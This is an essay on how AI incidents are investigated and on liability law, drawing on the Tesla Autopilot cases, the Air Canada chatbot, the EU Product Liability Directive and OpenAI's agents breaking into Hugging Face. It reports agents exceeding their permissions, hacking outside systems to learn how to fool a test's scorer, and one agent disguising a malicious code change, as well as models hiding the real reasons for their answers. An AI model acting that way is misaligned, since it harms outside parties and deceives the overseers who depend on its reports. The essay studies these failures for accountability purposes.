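A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what led to that answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to pick (A) on new questions even when it was wrong, but in their explanations they gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. These models are now old, but an investigator can't assume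 that newer ones explain their answers accurately.

Reasoning recorded while an agent works is more useful than an explanation requested later, because no investigator's question has shaped it. METR used such reasoning to show that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But METR also describes an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. A second AI model, which was helping METR analyse the transcripts, summarised the episode without making clear that the description was deceptive. An investigator who read only the agent's description and the second model's summary would have missed the deception.

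The agent's stated reason is still worth keeping as a lead that investigators can check against the rest of the log. If the heating agent reported that the valve was stuck but had never sent the valve a command, the report was false.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

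These duties are not yet in force because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The heating agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the letting agency would have to ask for logs in its contract.

Other laws require companies to report failures:

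| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Nobody; providers and deployers keep the logs | At least six months' storage | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since 2 August 2025 |
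| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US order on automated driving | Manufacturers and operators, to the federal car safety regulator | Five days for serious crashes | Current version in force since June 2025 |

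The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the EU's "undue delay" standard. A developer that has signed it should send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes a developer losing control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might not be reportable under the first definition, and a developer could dispute whether it met the second.

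The American order on reporting crashes covers those in which automated driving or certain driver-assistance features were on within 30 seconds of the impact. The reports give the regulator early notice, but companies can ask the regulator to withhold parts of them as confidential business information, so the public may learn that a crash happened but not what the car detected.

### Did the public learn the facts within a week?

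In 2019 Bryson and Theodorou wrote that within a week of every death so far involving a driverless car, newspapers had shown exactly what the car perceived, how it categorised it, what it did, "and even why".

In the best-known case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The public waited 67 days for investigators' first account of how the car had classified her, and 20 months for the full account.

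The claim is closer to the truth for a Tesla Model X that hit a motorway barrier in California on 23 March 2018, killing its driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Tesla published details a week later. According to Fortune (2018), the company wrote that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the journey and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said Tesla had been extremely cooperative with the data, but objected to its publishing details during the investigation.

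Tesla's account focused on the driver. In June, the NTSB added in its preliminary report that the car had accelerated from 62 to almost 71 miles an hour in the last three seconds before the crash, without braking. The investigators had depended on Tesla for much of the evidence because, as Fortune (2018) reported, the car stored its data in a format that only the company could read.

Bryson and Theodorou could fairly reply that a Tesla on Autopilot is not a driverless car. They were also right that recording such data is a design decision, and carmakers had decided to do it. The cars recorded a great deal, but outsiders could not always get the data. A crash in Florida, in the same year as their chapter, shows how long getting it can take.

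### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo that ended at a T-junction. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe on the far side of the junction.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides Leon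 and seriously injuring Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on. But although Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, the company had let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Tesla's records also showed that the system had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and started again. Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access.

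The most useful evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of data that included what the cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as it normally would. An engineer later testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database too.

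About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him but said it was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the computer containing the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The victims' lawyers spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot, which Tesla said it didn't have. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had extracted data from wrecked Teslas before. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held. The hacker objected that this could start automatic updates and destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a copy. That October he found the data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received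 the snapshot in 2019.

Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along. It could normally find a snapshot by searching for the identity number of the car's computer or of the trip, the company explained, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the victims had spent on recovering the data.

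Both sides could use the snapshot. The hacker's reconstruction showed that the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The victims could argue that the car had detected them and given no warning. Tesla could argue that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet, which gave an attentive driver about 11 seconds to react.

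In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving McGee, who had already settled with the victims, with the other 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts that Tesla has to pay:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
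| Total | $242.6 million |

The two sums for compensation together make up Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in total losses. The punitive damages were awarded against Tesla alone. The company had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Nobody can say how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably made a significant difference.

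Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups are asking the court to reverse the judgment, in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia are also asking for a reversal, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court doesn't reverse the judgment, the attorneys general want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million.

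In September, the victims replied that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is still pending, more than seven years after the crash.

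The victims got the snapshot because the police had kept the computers for five years and a stranger knew how to read them. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired long before then. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

### The Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had plenty of records. It still took them a week to discover that they were investigating the same event.

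OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, which OpenAI listed in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test of hacking ability; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline |
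| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the events and told Hugging Face |
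| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But the alert of 27 June needed no hindsight, because staff had investigated it and traced it to the tests.

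The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events during the attack, according to The Record, but had not identified the developer from those logs alone.

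The public account also changed as evidence arrived. OpenAI's first announcement did not reveal what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside. Dubach compared Hugging Face's notice of 16 July with its fuller reconstruction of 27 July, and thought the company had been right to leave some questions open in the first notice. OpenAI (2026) later added dated updates to its original announcement, so readers can see what it knew at each stage.

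### What METR could establish

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no fee, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

Their first visit, which OpenAI had planned as the only one, lasted two days. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI eventually gave them a much broader set. The final collection contained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

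The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. METR's team reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how complete their collection of transcripts was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. They concluded that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were missing pieces, so they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

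METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also questioned the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and OpenAI still described the attack that way in its August report. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, developers also have to protect the scoring system and the logs, because agents will try to make cheating look like honest work.

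METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation.

### What stayed unknown

METR's team could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same again. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data.

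METR could not rule out that agents had altered the records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the systems that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board significantly, but had no transcripts from that day to check. METR also could not explain why many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July.

Nobody could read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. The team saw no sign that the model had lied, but admitted that they might have missed it.

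OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all its transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the agreement. METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

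OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimates that the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff had also received alerts in June and July, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

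### When a report comes late

News of a second incident involving OpenAI took much longer to reach the organisation affected. The incident was unauthorised access in June 2026 to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government in September.

The government heard nothing for at least 63 days, counting from the latest possible date of the access, 30 June, to the earliest possible date of the report, 1 September. Evidence can be lost during such a delay. If a portal keeps its logs for 90 days, the record of a visit on 15 June disappears on 13 September. The government would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened inside its own system.

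The months alone do not show how long OpenAI waited once it knew, because the interval between August and September could be anything from one day to 60. A report should give four dates: when the event happened, when the company received the first sign of it, when someone understood what the sign meant, and when the company told those affected. A long gap between the first two dates suggests poor monitoring, between the second and third poor investigation, and between the last two reluctance or bad procedures. For Hugging Face, the last gap was less than a day, but staff had been investigating related behaviour since June.

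Outsiders can sometimes spot a late report without the company's help. The victim may announce the incident first, as Hugging Face did. An internal ticket may be dated before the company claims to have discovered the problem. Or the company may disclose several old incidents together, soon after a journalist or regulator has asked about one.

Most reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that investigates slowly gets more time. Legislators could instead start the deadline period at the first credible alert. That would produce more false alarms, and it could discourage companies from looking for problems. A short first notice would reduce the burden if the law let the company correct it later without a penalty for honest mistakes. For example, a two-line email would have let the government preserve the Medicare portal's logs.

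### Investigators who do not need an invitation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and leaves blame and compensation to the courts. It can demand documents and testimony, and it decides which questions matter. American law bars lawyers from using its conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies and their employees to be frank. Because it studies many accidents, it can notice when different companies make the same mistake.

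METR has much of the technical skill for such work but lacks the legal power. It acknowledges in its report that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh that concern.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. A public body could go further. It could order both companies to preserve their logs on the first day, choose the period to examine, and publish its findings without the developer's approval, leaving out only details that would help someone repeat the attack. Its staff would be expensive. It would also have to publish preliminary findings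 quickly, because a developer can replace a model several times during a 20-month investigation.

A body like this could also have asked why OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June, and who decided to restart them on 7 July. METR had agreed not to examine those questions. The NTSB asked similar ones about how Uber supervised its operators. OpenAI says it is reviewing its own handling of such incidents.

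## Proving a claim against a developer or seller

Safety investigators leave compensation to the courts, so an injured person still has to bring a claim and win it. A good claim can fail at any of several steps. She has to choose a legal ground, identify a defendant, get the evidence, prove that something was wrong with the product or the company's conduct, prove that it caused her harm, and overcome the company's defences.

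### Choosing a ground

Most claims over AI products rest on one of these grounds:

| Ground | What the claimant has to prove | Where an AI claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care, and this caused the harm | The company holds the evidence of how it built and tested the product |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | A court may decide that the AI is not a product, or the law may not cover the loss |
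| The company's own statement or act | The company said or did something unlawful through its AI | The law may require knowledge or intent, which perhaps no employee had |

Suppose the heating agent let the pipes freeze, and the neighbour whose flat flooded sues the seller. To prove negligence, she has to show that a careful seller would have set a minimum temperature, and the court may weigh the cost of that precaution against the risk, as in the Hand formula. For strict product liability, she has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, no matter how carefully the seller tested it. The third ground would help her less, because it suits cases in which a company's AI has made a promise, spread a falsehood or broken into something.

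The ground also affects whom she can sue. The letting agency didn't make or sell the agent, so she could normally bring a product claim against only the seller and the developer, but she could bring a negligence claim against all three. Lawyers often plead several grounds at once in case one fails.

### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the discount.

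Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

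Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he still had to show that the airline had not taken enough care. This was easy once the tribunal had decided that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, because the airline's web page contradicted the chatbot. He did not have to explain how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, and few claimants will have such clear evidence.

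Search engines are a harder case, which a Munich court considered in June 2026. Google's AI summaries draw on other people's pages, so Google can argue that it only reports what they say. But its model writes the summaries, which may include sentences that don't appear on any of those pages.

### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google, Character Technologies, which runs the service, and the company's two founders. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Garcia argued that the service's design made it dangerous for children.

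Character Technologies replied that the service was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the supplier of a component.

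The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* only allowed the case to continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it had caused Setzer's death, so the next family to sue will have to argue both points from the beginning.

State governments may be less willing to settle in private. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text, and many of their accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August. A state can pay for a long case and does not have to prove that a product injured it.

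### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European lawyers argued for decades about whether the EU's 1985 law on defective products covered software. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question by including software in its definition of a product (Article 4). Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles, extend the rule to software that runs in the cloud and treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers.

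Liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault, so it is stricter than Bryson and Theodorou's due-diligence test.

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and some law firms still give that date, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a chatbot from 2025 could come under the new rules if it is substantially updated after the start date, because the update may count as a new product, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for defects in that software.

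### A wrong dose of insulin

Suppose that in January 2027 a small company starts selling an app for people with diabetes. It runs on a model that the seller rents from a much larger developer. A patient tells the app what she is about to eat, and it calculates how much insulin she should inject. She needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate.

One day in March, the developer updates the model. That evening she enters 200 grams of cooked pasta, which contains about 60 grams of carbohydrate, so she needs 6 units. The updated model treats the weight of the pasta as the weight of the carbohydrate, and the app displays a dose of 20 units. She injects the insulin, faints and breaks her hip. Her lost earnings and care cost €18,000, and her country's courts would add €12,000 for pain.

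She can sue the seller, which counts as the manufacturer under Articles 4 and 8 because it developed the app and put its name on it. The developer is also liable because it made a defective component that the seller chose to include. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. A shop that sold her the product would be liable only if no responsible company in the EU could be identified and the shop failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

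**Getting the evidence.** Article 9 requires her to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her screenshot of the recommendation and the hospital's record of her blood sugar should be enough. The court can then order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, including its logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the seller to present the evidence in a form she can understand, so the seller can't just send her code she can't read.

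**Proving the defect.** Under Article 7, the app is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers how people could foreseeably use it, who its intended users are, and how its ability to keep learning affects it. A label telling users to check every dose would not be a defence, because under the recitals, listing a defective product's dangers does not make it safe. The recitals also provide that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This largely closes the supposed responsibility gap for the injuries the Directive covers.

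The seller refuses to hand over its logs, so the court must presume under Article 10 that the app was defective. The patient does not have to prove that the seller was hiding anything. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the crash data on purpose. Under Article 10, the company's failure to disclose evidence at its disposal could itself have led to a presumption against it.

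A seller that recorded nothing has nothing to disclose, so under the recitals a product is presumed defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties don't apply to AI inside medical devices until August 2028, so until then the patient would have to find such a duty in another law. She could also argue that a dose more than three times too high was an obvious malfunction, since an obvious malfunction creates the same presumption.

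Other patients' cases could also help her. According to Chambers, the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could be classed as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The argument should be even stronger for software, because everyone using the same version runs the same code.

**Proving the cause.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. For example, dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. A seller's argument that a presumed defect is not an "established" one would seem weak if the seller has had the chance to rebut the presumption and hasn't.

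Some causal links are much harder to prove, such as the effect of months of conversation on a user's mental health. Under Article 10, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Under the European Union's recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings, or even how those workings make the case difficult.

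In its defence, the seller could say that the app worked when it went on sale and that the update broke it. Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer for defects that arise later, but not if they come from software updates within its control. Control includes updates that the manufacturer authorises another company to supply. If the seller agreed to accept new versions of the model automatically, it therefore can't blame the developer.

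The seller could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. A court would judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the seller knew. The defence would fail here because anyone could have found the defect by testing the app with a plate of pasta. Article 18 lets countries remove the defence for some kinds of product.

The developer has a better defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect was caused by the product's design or by instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. If the seller had given the model standing instructions to treat all weights as carbohydrate, the developer could escape liability. The two companies might dispute this for years, but if both are liable, Article 12 lets the patient recover the whole €30,000 from either of them. Article 14 then lets the company that paid seek a contribution from the other.

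Her own conduct may reduce the award. The seller could argue that she should have noticed such a large dose, and if the court put 20% of the responsibility on her, she would receive €24,000. A hacker's interference would not reduce the award, because under Article 13 a company's liability stays the same when a third party contributed to the harm. A clause in the app's terms would not reduce it either, because Article 15 stops companies from limiting their liability to injured people.

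She has three years to start her claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The presumptions don't guarantee that she wins. The seller could show that she typed the wrong number, or that the app recommended 6 units and she misread it. The logs would be the best evidence of either, so an honest seller has a strong reason to keep them and hand them over.

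### When a wrong answer is only information

According to the Directive's recitals, information is not a product, so the seller might argue that its app only gave the patient information, like a medical textbook with a misprint. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a product liability claim over an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because its advice was wrong.

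That argument is weak for the insulin app, because the patient's complaint concerns the software's calculation. It could be stronger for the pharmacy's chatbot that gave a father the wrong dose for his daughter, since the chatbot gave information much as a leaflet would. But it would be odd if a company could escape liability by having its software state the dose in a sentence.

### An agent that only loses money

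Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy a laptop for up to €900, and it sends the money to a fake shop. The agent has failed badly, but the Directive gives her nothing. Article 6 covers only these kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Money lost without any of the damage in the other column |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or a breach of privacy, by itself |
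| Property used privately, or partly for work | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for work, even if also used privately |

The user could try to recover the money from her bank, or sue the agent's seller for breach of contract. She could also claim negligence, though some countries seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the seller's website had promised that the agent would buy only from verified shops, she could rely on that promise. Moffatt, whose claim was also for purely financial loss, relied on the chatbot's statement in the same way.

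The Directive also excludes claims by companies for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It would cover the €40,000 of flood damage to the neighbour's flat if she lived there, but a court might reject her claim if she used the flat only for business.

### National laws that are late

A directive requires governments to change their own laws, and people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. According to Mondaq, Hungary was the only one of the 27 member states to have adopted such a law as of June 2026, while ten others had published drafts. Germany was further along than most, since its cabinet had approved a bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026).

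Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline of 9 December. Five days before that date, it had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute. An injured person may then have to sue the government, which is a much worse option than suing the company.

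Even countries that meet the deadline may apply the rules differently. The Directive forbids them to be stricter or more lenient unless it says otherwise, but Mondaq found notable differences between the drafts. National courts will also have to decide what "plausible" and "excessive difficulties" mean. Until they do, patients and companies can't predict the result of a case like the insulin claim with much confidence.

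### When a court presumes that the computer works

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After that, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It obtained about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was accused of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data, but the trial went ahead without it, and a judge sent her to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant.

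In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Most computers work most of the time, and trials would take much longer if someone had to prove that every clock was right. But the presumption that a computer worked failed in the Horizon cases because a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge the system, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. A fairer rule would make whoever relies on a computer disclose its error records before the court presumes that it worked. Such a rule matters even more for language models, which can make mistakes without any sign of a breakdown. In January 2025, the British government asked for evidence about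 changing the presumption.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, *LASST v. OpenAI*, will test how much the law helps plaintiffs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing under California's computer crime law, which applies only to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission. The federal hacking law requires intent, which Mondaq points out is similarly difficult to prove because no human at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't establish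 that OpenAI knew what they knew.

LASST quotes agents' reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". It may have a stronger argument if it relies on what OpenAI's employees knew. They found on 5 July that agents controlled an internal service, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. That is strong evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

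LASST must also show that it suffered harm itself. It knows of no AI agent that has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It says instead that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same unfair competition law because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies.

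OpenAI, which says the lawsuit has no merit, could attack it on either point. In early October the case was still too new for a ruling. LASST isn't asking for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, wasn't suing. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and companies that depend on the same large customers and suppliers may have commercial reasons not to sue each other.

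### Laws still in dispute

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have covered companies as well as individuals, and losses such as discrimination that the product law leaves out. It would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. According to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which left those claims to national law.

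*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covered testing and development. That would fill a gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before a finished product was on the market. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

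Italy acted alone in adopting Decree 160/2026, which has been in force since 30 September and lets courts order either side, or a third party, to disclose an AI system's logs and safety documents. If a party refuses without justification, the judge may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. According to Mondaq, the decree creates no new strict liability but applies to both contract and other civil claims. The shopping agent's user could therefore use it to obtain the agent's logs.

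The decree also makes courts presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage, unless the company proves otherwise. This will help few claimants at first, because most of the Act's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027 or later. Claimants can also sue a company's insurer directly, up to the policy limit, and the company has 30 days to say whether it is insured.

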